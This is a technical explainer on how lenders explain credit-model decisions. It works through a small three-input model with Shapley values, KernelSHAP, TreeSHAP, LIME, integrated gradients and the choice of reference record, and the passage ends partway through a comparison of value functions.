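# Explaining a model's decision: attributing it to inputs and their interactions, tracing its steps, and what banks must explain

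## What has to be explained when a model declines a loan?

Credit scoring is the use of statistics to estimate how likely a borrower is to fall behind on a debt. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) traces it to 1941, when the economist David Durand applied discriminant analysis, an early method for sorting cases into groups, to instalment loans. Today a lender typically runs an application through a model and compares the resulting score with a cutoff. If the score falls on the wrong side of the cutoff, the lender refuses the loan or has a member of staff review the application. US law entitles the applicant to reasons, and bank supervisors expect a bank to understand the models it runs. How hard it is to give reasons depends on the kind of model and on what the person asking wants to know.

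### From a credit record to a decision

A bank builds its model from past customers, using each one's record at the time of application and whether they later defaulted. A fitting procedure adjusts the model until its estimates match those outcomes as closely as they can. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 19 public credit-default datasets, notes that a lender learns the outcomes months or years after making the loan. It also warns that many public datasets include columns, such as recovered amounts, that a lender could fill in only after the default. A model that relies on such columns performs better in tests than it could on new applications.

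Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, use the usual decision rule in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The model estimates a probability of default, p, from the applicant's record, and the bank declines the application if p is above a threshold it has chosen. The researchers prefer to explain the log odds of default instead of the probability, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% gives log odds of 0, and 5% gives about −3. A model can add up the effects of separate inputs in log odds without producing a probability below 0 or above 1.

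When a loan officer makes the final decision, an explanation of the model's score covers only part of that decision. The European Central Bank's supervisory arm held workshops with a small sample of banks and reported in November 2025 that credit-scoring models at these banks support human decision-makers, except that the banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans.

### The scorecard and its reasons

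The points-based scorecard is the most readable credit model. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) describes risk scores as models that award points on a limited set of criteria and that a person can work out by hand.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how its staff built a credit-scoring model. They began with 312 characteristics, which are facts summarizing a credit file, such as the number of months since the oldest account opened. They divided each characteristic into ranges, called attributes, keeping only the divisions that made a statistically significant difference to repayment and requiring risk to move in one direction across the ranges. They then used stepwise regression on the records of 200,437 people to select 19 characteristics and assign points to each attribute. A person's score is the sum of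 the points for their attributes. On the scorecard for people with two or fewer accounts, having five or more public records and derogatory accounts with over $100 owing counts for minus 425 points, on a scale where 1,000 means certain good repayment.

When a credit score is a sum of points, the reasons for a denial can be calculated from those points. *Credit Score Reason Codes*, a consumer guide on Credit.com, describes subtracting the points the applicant received for each characteristic from the most that anyone can receive, then listing the characteristics by points lost, largest first. Lenders pass the result on as numbered reason codes. In Xactus' *FICO Classic Reason Codes* (2025), code 02 means "Level of delinquency on accounts" and code 10 refers to the proportion of balances to credit limits. FICO (2025), the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, uses code 07 at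 all three national credit bureaus for "Account payment history is too new to rate".

Even people with scores in the high 700s or 800s get negative codes, according to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, generally for characteristics on which they score just below the maximum. Codes worked out in this way explain why a score is less than perfect, but not necessarily why it fell below the lender's cutoff.

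Nair and colleagues give a formula for comparing a declined applicant with an accepted one. If the score is a weighted sum of inputs, each input's contribution to the gap between the two scores is its weight times the difference between the applicants on that input. These contributions add up to the whole gap.

The drawback of this is rigidity. Many bank scorecards calculate points by multiplying each category's "weight of evidence" by a regression coefficient. The weight of evidence measures how common the category is among defaulters relative to non-defaulters. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) observe in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that using 85% of a credit limit therefore has the same weight of evidence for someone with fifteen years of clean history as for someone who opened a first account two years ago and has lately fallen behind. The Federal Reserve's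 staff partly solved the problem by building three scorecards, for thin files, clean files and files with serious blemishes, each with its own characteristics and points. This brings in interactions, because the thinness of a file now affects how many points its other facts earn.

### A model with three inputs

A very small model is enough to show the difficulty. It has three yes/no inputs, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if not:

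- U, high card utilisation: the applicant is using most of the available credit limit
- D, recent delinquency: the applicant has lately missed payments
- Y, young credit file: the applicant's credit history is short

The model score is

score = −3 + 1.0U + 0.8D + 1.2(U × Y)

The score is the log odds of default, so a higher score means higher risk, the opposite of US consumer credit scores. The bank declines every application that scores above a cutoff of −1.5, a default probability of about 18%. The weights are invented, but the inputs are ordinary and match the three reason codes quoted above. With three yes/no inputs, only eight kinds of applicant are possible.

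| U | D | Y | Score | Default probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | 4.7% | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3.0 | 4.7% | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.2 | 10.0% | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2.2 | 10.0% | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 11.9% | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.2 | 23.1% | decline |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 31.0% | decline |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 50.0% | decline |

Applicant A, in the bottom row, has all three marks against them, a score of 0 and a 50% chance of default. The applicant in the top row has no marks against them and about a 5% chance of default. The last column reduces to the rule "decline if U and (Y or D)".

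Without its final term, 1.2(U × Y), the model would be a scorecard, and a lender could read off the reasons as 1.0 for utilisation and 0.8 for delinquency. With that term, this method leaves part of the score unexplained. Switching on one input at a time from the clean record raises the score by 1.0 for U, 0.8 for D and nothing for Y, a total of 1.8. But Applicant A scores 3.0 above the clean record. The missing 1.2 comes from utilisation and the young file together, so it has no place in a list with one line per characteristic. Nair and colleagues observe that in any linear model with a single product term, the difference involves both inputs, so someone has to decide how to divide it between them.

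The explanation also depends on the scale. Delinquency always adds 0.8 to the log odds, but it raises the probability by about 5 percentage points for an applicant with an otherwise clean record (4.7% to 10.0%) and by 19 points for one who already has high utilisation and a young file (31.0% to 50.0%). Anyone who explained the probabilities would report an interaction between delinquency and the other inputs, even though the score contains no such interaction.

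### Models that are harder to read

A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests that ends in a number. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. Two trees and a starting value of −3 reproduce the small model exactly. One tree tests D and adds 0.8 if it is true. The other tests U and adds nothing if it is false. If U is true, it then tests Y and adds 2.2 for a young file or 1.0 for an older one. This tree captures the interaction between U and Y by testing Y only when U is true.

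Two decision trees are easy to read, but boosted credit models contain hundreds and have, as *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* puts it, "no scorecard-style coefficient table to give a regulator". Lenders accept this because the models predict better. That paper cites a benchmark of 41 classifiers by Lessmann and colleagues (2015) in which ensembles gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), the boosting program XGBoost reached a KS statistic of 40.4% on loan data, against 28.8% for logistic regression. KS is the widest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad borrowers. Tree ensembles also beat neural networks on typical credit data, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), though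 their margin over logistic regression is "material but not overwhelming". The banks at the ECB Banking Supervision workshops mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a non-linear function to the result. A bank that owns the network can inspect all of its weights, of which there may be thousands or millions, but no single weight corresponds to a reason that a loan officer would recognise. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) even say that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep network's output to combinations of its inputs. Their paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), a body within the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors.

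A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To get a credit assessment from one, a developer has to turn the applicant's record into a written prompt. The CALM benchmark includes five credit-scoring and financial-distress datasets converted this way, according to Liashkov and colleagues. A language model has billions of parameters, and its output also depends on chance. It picks each next word at random from the likely candidates, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, so the same input can produce different outputs. An explanation of one run may therefore not apply to the next.

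Language models can also put another model's explanation into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* reports that in its tests they reliably reproduced a ranking of inputs when the prompt supplied it. When they are used this way, the credit model still makes the decision, and the bank has to explain that model.

### What "why" can mean

Someone who asks why the bank declined Applicant A may want to know which inputs mattered. A feature attribution shows this by dividing the 3.0 points among utilisation, delinquency and the young file, giving each a signed number. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all the orders in which inputs can be added.

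The question may instead be about how inputs combine. In the small model, a young file adds 1.2 to the score when utilisation is high and nothing otherwise. An attribution can give the young file a positive number for Applicant A, but one can't tell from that number that the effect would vanish if the card balances were low.

Another thing to explain is the steps that led from the record to the refusal. The formula does a multiplication and some additions, then compares the result with −1.5. In the two trees, the steps are the branches that Applicant A's record follows. A network computes a long series of intermediate values that nobody has labelled. In a bank, the decision may also involve fixed policy rules and a person's judgement.

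These questions can have different answers for the score and for the decision. Removing only Applicant A's delinquency lowers the score to −0.8, and removing only the young file lowers it to −1.2, but the loan is still refused in both cases. Utilisation is the only input whose removal on its own gets the loan approved, with a score of −2.2. The delinquency therefore contributes to the score of 0 but, with the rest of the record unchanged, makes no difference to the decision. For an applicant with the same high utilisation and delinquency but an older file, removing the delinquency would get the loan approved.

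### Who is asking

Everything said so far about Applicant A is local explanation, which concerns one output for one person. Global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, for instance that file age affects the score only when utilisation is high. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that individual customers mostly need local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones. Neither kind can replace the other. If one applicant in a hundred combined high utilisation with a young file, file age would look almost irrelevant on average across the bank's applicants, even though it plays a part in 1.2 of the 3.0 points for Applicant A.

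US law requires lenders to give reasons so that rejected applicants can "learn where and how their credit status is deficient", according to a statement of the law's purpose quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. According to the same passage, lenders who know they must explain their decisions can be expected to be less inclined to discriminate. An applicant may also want to know what to change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a layperson may be better served by a counterfactual explanation, such as the statement that the bank would have approved a mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. It would help Applicant A to know that reducing the card balances would be enough to get the loan.

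A model validator, who works for the bank but independently of the people who built the model, has to judge whether it is conceptually sound and fit for its purpose. For the small model, a validator would want to know whether short histories really make high utilisation more dangerous, or whether the 1.2 rests on a handful of unusual defaults in the data. No explanation of Applicant A's refusal can answer that. A supervisor, who oversees the bank from outside, has to check whether the bank complies with the rules and whether the model hides unlawful discrimination or underpriced risk. The supervisor therefore needs more technical detail than a customer could use. But even specialists can absorb only so much detail, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes at once.

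Policy documents use the terms "explainability" and "interpretability" for these issues, but disagree on which is which. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a human why a model produced its output. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it reached that output. By these definitions, an inherently interpretable model is always explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable. A scorecard is both. An ensemble of several hundred trees is not interpretable, but a bank can still partly explain its outputs with post hoc techniques, which analyse a model after it has produced a result. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes the findings of such techniques as evidence about a model rather than an exact record of its workings.

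The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses these meanings. In *AI RMF 1.0*, its 2023 framework for managing the risks of AI, explainability refers to how a system made a decision, and interpretability refers to why, including what the decision means to the user. A bank that promises an explainable credit model is therefore promising reasons by the FSI's definition, but an account of the mechanism by NIST's. The banks that met the ECB's supervisors in 2025 did not agree on what explainability meant either.

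## How is a prediction divided among its inputs?

Some models allow only one sensible way to divide the score among the inputs, but most modern credit models allow many. Each feature attribution method uses a rule to choose among them.

### Weighted sums

For a score that is a weighted sum of inputs, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , where b is a constant, Nair and colleagues' formula gives input i a contribution of

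φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the value of that input for the reference, the record with which the bank compares the applicant. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, derive the same formula with the average customer as the reference, assuming that the inputs are independent. If three customers in ten have high card utilisation and its weight is 1.0, having it contributes 1.0 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7 to the score. Not having it contributes −0.3, so the same input can count in an applicant's favour.

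In a weighted sum, a bank can work out each input's contribution without looking at the rest of the record, but this stops working once inputs interact. In the small credit model, switching on Applicant A's inputs one at a time from the clean record accounted for only 1.8 of the 3.0 points. Switching them off one at a time from Applicant A's record gives 2.2 for utilisation, 0.8 for delinquency and 1.2 for the young file, which sum to 4.2. The lower total omits the joint effect of 1.2, and the higher one counts it twice.

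### Averaging over all orders

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved this problem in 1953 for cooperative games, in which several players earn a payoff together and have to divide it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes his solution. The players join one by one, and each gets the amount they add to the payoff by joining. That amount depends on who has already joined, so each player's share is the average over all possible joining orders.

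For a credit decision, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the change in the score. An input "joins" when its value changes from the reference's to the applicant's. Three inputs can join in six orders. The table shows how much each input adds for Applicant A, with the clean record as the reference.

| Order | Utilisation (U) | Delinquency (D) | Young file (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, D, Y | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
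| U, Y, D | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| D, U, Y | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| D, Y, U | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Y, U, D | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Y, D, U | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each row sums to 3.0, so the averages do too. The extra 1.2 goes to whichever of utilisation and the young file is added later, and each is added later in half of the orders.

Listing orders soon becomes wasteful, because many of them give the same result. The effect of adding utilisation depends on which inputs have already joined, but not on the order in which they did so. The usual formula therefore runs over sets of inputs, called coalitions:

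φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every coalition S that leaves out input i. Here d is the total number of inputs and |S| is the number in S. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values, minus the output for the reference. The second bracket is the effect of adding input i to S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. For utilisation, the coalitions are the empty set, {D}, {Y} and {D, Y}, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The sum is 1.0/3 + 1.0/6 + 2.2/6 + 2.2/3 = 1.6, as in the table.

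### The axioms

Other rules would also give three numbers that sum to 3.0. The case for Shapley's rule is that he proved it to be the only one with four properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole difference, Σφᵢ = v(N), where N is the set of all inputs.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Dummy: if adding i never changes the value of any coalition, φᵢ = 0.
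- Linearity: if v = a·v₁ + b·v₂, then φᵢ(v) = a·φᵢ(v₁) + b·φᵢ(v₂).

The small model shows why these axioms allow only one division. By linearity, we can divide the terms 1.0U, 0.8D and 1.2(U × Y) separately and add the results. In the term 1.0U, delinquency and the young file are dummies and get nothing, so efficiency gives the whole 1.0 to utilisation. By the same reasoning, delinquency gets the 0.8. In the product term, utilisation and the young file are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 0.6. Shapley's general proof works the same way, as Sarpong and Commey explain, because any value function is a weighted sum of simple games in which a given group of players earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise.

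Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a different set of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that an input's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the input's effect grows or stays the same in every coalition. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that an older method for trees, named after Saabas, lacks this property. The Saabas method follows the applicant's route down a tree and credits each test with the resulting change in the average output. In effect, it uses only the order in which the tree tests the inputs. In the paper's example, a tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A modified tree adds 10 for any patient with a cough, and therefore tests for cough first. With equal numbers of patients in each group, the Saabas figure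 for cough falls from 40 to 25, although cough now matters more. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

The symmetry axiom is easier to dispute. It splits the 1.2 equally because utilisation and the young file play the same role in the arithmetic, but a lender might reasonably regard the young file as a circumstance and high utilisation as the problem, and attribute the whole 1.2 to utilisation. Lundberg and colleagues told 34 participants recruited online that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80 because of a fever and a cough together, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer, though some people gave more to one symptom. This supports the axiom only for a case in which the order of the tests was all that distinguished the two inputs.

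### Which output to divide

The axioms do not determine which of the model's outputs to explain. Nair and colleagues prefer log odds. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much SHAP results vary between runs, explains predicted probabilities. The choice of output can change how the reasons rank. Applicant A's probability of default is about 45 percentage points above that of the clean record. The same six orders give 22.3 of those points to utilisation, 12.1 to the young file and 10.8 to delinquency. That puts delinquency third, but on the log-odds scale it came second, with 0.8 against 0.6 for the young file.

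The reversal comes from the shape of the probability curve, which is steeper near 50% than near 5%. A short file has an effect only when utilisation is high, where the curve is fairly steep. A lender that reported the top two reasons would therefore name delinquency on one scale and the short file on the other, for the same applicant and model.

One can also divide the decision itself among the inputs, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Adding utilisation changes the decision from approval to refusal in four of the six orders, and adding delinquency or the young file does so in one order each. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

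### Why exact computation is expensive

Each input is either in a coalition or out of it, so d inputs form 2ᵈ coalitions. The small model has eight. The Federal Reserve's scorecard with 19 characteristics would have 524,288, and a model with 30 inputs would have more than a billion. When the reference is a group of records, each coalition also requires an average over the whole group. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) reports that exact calculation for neural networks is #P-hard, which means that nobody expects to find a fast exact method that works for all of them.

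One can still estimate the average by drawing orders at random. According to Sarpong and Commey, Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed this before SHAP existed. The estimate has no systematic error, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn. In the small model, a random order gives utilisation either 1.0 or 2.2 with equal probability, so a single draw is off by 0.6. Drawing 100 orders reduces the typical error to 0.06, but reducing it to 0.01 takes 3,600 orders.

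### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee found a more economical way to use the model's output on each coalition. Their method, KernelSHAP, fits a simple additive model,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

where zᵢ is 1 if input i has joined and 0 if not. It chooses the φs by weighted least squares, so that g comes as close as possible to the real model's output across the coalitions. A coalition of size |z| gets the weight

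(d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|) ]

where C(d, |z|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces g to match the reference's score and the applicant's score exactly. Very small and very large coalitions count most. With ten inputs, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting g to all coalitions with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values. In practice KernelSHAP samples some of the coalitions.

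In the small model, the six coalitions between the empty and the full one have equal weights, and the best-fitting values are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.6. With these values, g is off by 0.6 for four of the six coalitions. For example, it gives a score of −2.4 for someone whose only mark is a young file, but the model gives −3.0. Shapley values divide the applicant's total correctly, but they can be a bad guide to what the score would be if part of the record changed.

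KernelSHAP works on any kind of model because it only needs to run the model, but it is slow. Hwang and colleagues used a typical setting of 100 reference records, called background rows, and at most 1,024 coalitions, which requires up to about 100,000 model evaluations per applicant. On Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers with ten inputs, one run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per case. Ten inputs form exactly 1,024 coalitions, so the limit covered them all, but the 100 background rows were still a sample, and drawing a different sample can change which inputs rank highest.

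### TreeSHAP

For decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a way to compute Shapley values without an exponential number of steps. Because Shapley values are linear, those of an ensemble are the sums of the values for its trees. Within a tree, only the inputs tested on the way to a leaf can affect whether a record arrives there. Since the Shapley weights depend only on the size of a coalition, the algorithm does not have to list the coalitions. As it goes down the tree, it tracks what share of the coalitions of each size would reach each branch. This reduces the work from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ steps to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, M the number of inputs and D the depth. For 100 inputs and trees of depth 10, a factor of about 10³⁰ becomes 100. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

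TreeSHAP is called exact because it computes the average over coalitions exactly, but it still needs a rule for what a tree outputs when some inputs are unknown. The original version, called path-dependent, follows both branches whenever the tree tests an unknown input and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. Background SHAP instead fills in the unknown inputs from each of a set of reference records, runs the tree on each completed input, and averages the outputs.

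An invented training set shows how much this matters. Of its 100 people, 40 have high utilisation, and 10 of those have young files. Of the other 60, 30 have young files. The small model's tree for utilisation and file age outputs 2.2 for Applicant A and averages 0.52 across the 100 people, which leaves 1.68 to divide. The tree could test file age before utilisation and still give everyone the same output.

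| Method | Utilisation | Young file |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, utilisation tested first | 1.050 | 0.630 |
| Path-dependent, file age tested first | 1.305 | 0.375 |
| Background of all 100 records, either tree | 1.140 | 0.540 |

The two path-dependent rows describe the same function and data, but they differ because the algorithm uses only the proportions stored in each tree. When the only known input is that the file is young, and the tree tests utilisation first, the algorithm uses the share of all people who have high utilisation, 40%, and computes an average output of 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88. But only ten of the 40 people with young files have high utilisation, so the true average for that group is 0.55. A tree that tests file age first gives the correct average here, but gives a wrong one when only utilisation is known.

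*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods with implementation invariance, meaning that the attributions depend only on the function a model computes, not on how the model is built. The table shows that background SHAP has this property but the path-dependent version does not. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge the inconsistency but say that the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is efficient.

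That reason is now weaker. Nadel and Wettenstein's program WOODELF turns each route through a tree into a logical formula and computes background SHAP in time that grows only linearly with the amount of data. On a dataset with 127 inputs, it explained the predictions for 3 million records against a background of 5 million in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. A bank with a tree-based model can now choose how to handle unknown inputs based on the merits of each method rather than its speed.

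The path-dependent calculation has also changed. Wettenstein and colleagues write the Shapley value in another way. They let every input other than i join independently with probability p, take the average effect of adding i, and average that over p from 0 to 1. In the small model, the young file is present with probability p, so adding utilisation raises the score by 1.0 + 1.2p on average. Averaged over p, this is 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. In a real tree the effect is a longer polynomial in p. They evaluate it at eight fixed points and take a weighted average, a standard technique called Gauss–Legendre quadrature. Eight points give the exact answer if no route through the tree tests more than 16 different inputs, and in their experiments the error on longer routes was too small to show in the output.

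On a model of 1,000 trees up to 16 levels deep, the new method cut the time to explain 1,000 records from 7.8 seconds to 1.3. It also fixed a fault in the older algorithm, in which rounding errors stopped the contributions from adding up properly in trees deeper than 32 levels. XGBoost switched to the new method in June 2026, according to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a year before SHAP. They reasoned that a complicated model may look simple near a single record and can be described there with a few weights. They did not start from axioms.

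LIME first describes the record as yes/no items that a person can understand, such as whether a word appears in a text. It then creates thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of these items switched off, and runs the model on every copy. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally, LIME picks a small number of items, uses them to fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, and gives the coefficients as the explanation.

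Only eight copies are possible for Applicant A. Suppose the sample contains each equally often, and every switched-off input halves a copy's weight. The best linear fit to the scores has coefficients of 1.8 for utilisation, 0.8 for delinquency and 0.8 for the young file. These sum to 3.4, although the gap between the two applicants is 3.0. A very wide neighbourhood, in which all eight copies count equally, gives 1.6, 0.8 and 0.6. As the neighbourhood narrows, the coefficients approach 2.2, 0.8 and 1.2, which are the effects of removing one input at a time from Applicant A's record. The young file's contribution can therefore double depending on σ, which the person running LIME has to choose.

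LIME fits the same kind of additive model as KernelSHAP, but Lundberg and Lee criticise it because its weights are a matter of judgement, so its coefficients need not sum to the right total and can violate consistency. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the sampling also adds some randomness. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the record. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

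LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Errors this large can be detected without knowing the exact value of a coefficient. LIME would probably also expose a credit model that relied on recovered amounts, which a lender knows only after a default.

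### Integrated gradients

A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its inputs, so one can calculate its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. Using the gradient as an input's weight can miss that input's contribution, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although it accounts for the entire output.

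Their remedy is to add up the gradients along the way. Integrated gradients starts at a reference record x′ and moves in a straight line to the applicant's record x, changing all the inputs together:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, calculating the gradient once at each. The amount of computation therefore does not double with each additional input.

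The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which is the counterpart of efficiency. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up all the small changes along the line gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness most useful when the size of the score matters and not just the top category, and give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit features.

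The small model's formula also accepts fractions, so the method works on it. At a fraction α of the way from the clean record to Applicant A, the gradient for utilisation is 1.0 + 1.2α, which integrates to 1.6 as α goes from 0 to 1. Delinquency gets 0.8 and the young file 0.6. These are the Shapley values again, because Wettenstein and colleagues use the same integral, with p in place of α.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value do not always divide a prediction in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a reference of (0, 0) and an applicant at (1, 3). On the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because neither raises the output without the other. The researchers admit that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer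 one result over the other", but they object that Shapley values require running a network on mixtures of two records, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, since the line from the clean record to Applicant A passes through a record with half a delinquency. Integrated gradients is also of little use for boosted trees, whose output changes in steps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

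Sarpong and Commey conclude from such cases that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It is built around the choices that determine the result, including the value function, the reference, the path from one record to the other, and how a method alters the inputs. For Applicant A, the statement "utilisation: 1.6" omits most of these choices. A usable report would add that 1.6 is a Shapley value of the log odds of default, calculated over all eight coalitions against a single clean record.

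### Permutation importance

Banks also rank inputs by their importance to the model as a whole, often with permutation importance. As Lundberg and colleagues describe it, one randomly shuffles an input's values across the records of a test dataset and measures how much the model's error increases. If the model relies on that input, its predictions get worse.

Permutation importance is a global measure of how much an input contributes to the model's accuracy, so computing it requires knowing who defaulted. Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients explain what the model computed for one applicant, whether or not the prediction was right. An input that moves many scores without improving the predictions can have large Shapley values and a permutation importance of about zero.

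Shuffling file age among the 100 people in the invented training set would change the scores of about 18 of them, since file age has no effect on the 60 with low utilisation. A validator could use the resulting figure to judge whether file age is worth having in the model, but the figure would be the same for every applicant.

A bank that wants a global ranking of inputs in the same units as its individual explanations can average the absolute Shapley values over many applicants. Lundberg and colleagues found that this average and permutation importance both ranked cough above fever in their modified disease model, where cough has the larger effect. Two measures that boosting programs commonly supply did not rank cough above fever: the number of times the trees test an input, and the total reduction in error from those tests.

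## With whom should the applicant be compared?

Utilisation gets 1.6 of Applicant A's 3.0 points if the bank compares A with someone with a clean record. The bank could instead compare A with someone it approved despite high card utilisation, who has no recent delinquency and an older file. That applicant scores −2.0, which leaves a difference of 2.0 to explain. Utilisation now gets nothing, because it is high for both applicants, and delinquency still gets 0.8. The young file gets 1.2 in every order, because utilisation is high throughout. File age has replaced utilisation as the leading reason, although the model and A's record have not changed.

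The small model approves five kinds of applicant, and any of them could serve as the reference.

| Reference | Its score | Utilisation | Delinquency | Young file | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | −3.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Young file only | −3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Delinquency only | −2.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Delinquency and young file | −2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
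| High utilisation only | −2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

An input gets zero whenever the applicant and the reference have the same value for it, no matter how much it adds to the risk. Every row is a correct Shapley calculation, so a bank can't choose between them on mathematical grounds.

### Three value functions

To compare A with a whole population instead of one person, a bank has to choose a value function, v(S), the rule for the model's output when only some of A's inputs, the set S, are known. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that researchers had used several such rules while citing the same proof that the Shapley value is unique. In the three rules that matter most here, the inputs in S have A's values.

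- Fixed baseline: the other inputs take their values from one reference record, and v(S) is the model's output for the combined record.
- Independent replacement, usually called interventional: as in background SHAP, the other inputs take their values from each record in a group in turn, and v(S) is the average output.
- Conditional averaging: v(S) is the average output for only those people in the group whose values for the inputs in S match the applicant's.

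The invented training set of 100 people shows the difference. Of the 40 people with high utilisation, 10 have young files, compared with 30 of the other 60. The table covers only the part of the score that depends on these two inputs. For Applicant A, that part is 2.2.

| Value function | Output if only utilisation is known | Output if only file age is known | Utilisation's share | Young file's share |
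|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (clean record) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.600 | 0.600 |
| Interventional | 1.48 | 0.88 | 1.140 | 0.540 |
| Conditional | 1.30 | 0.55 | 1.215 | 0.465 |

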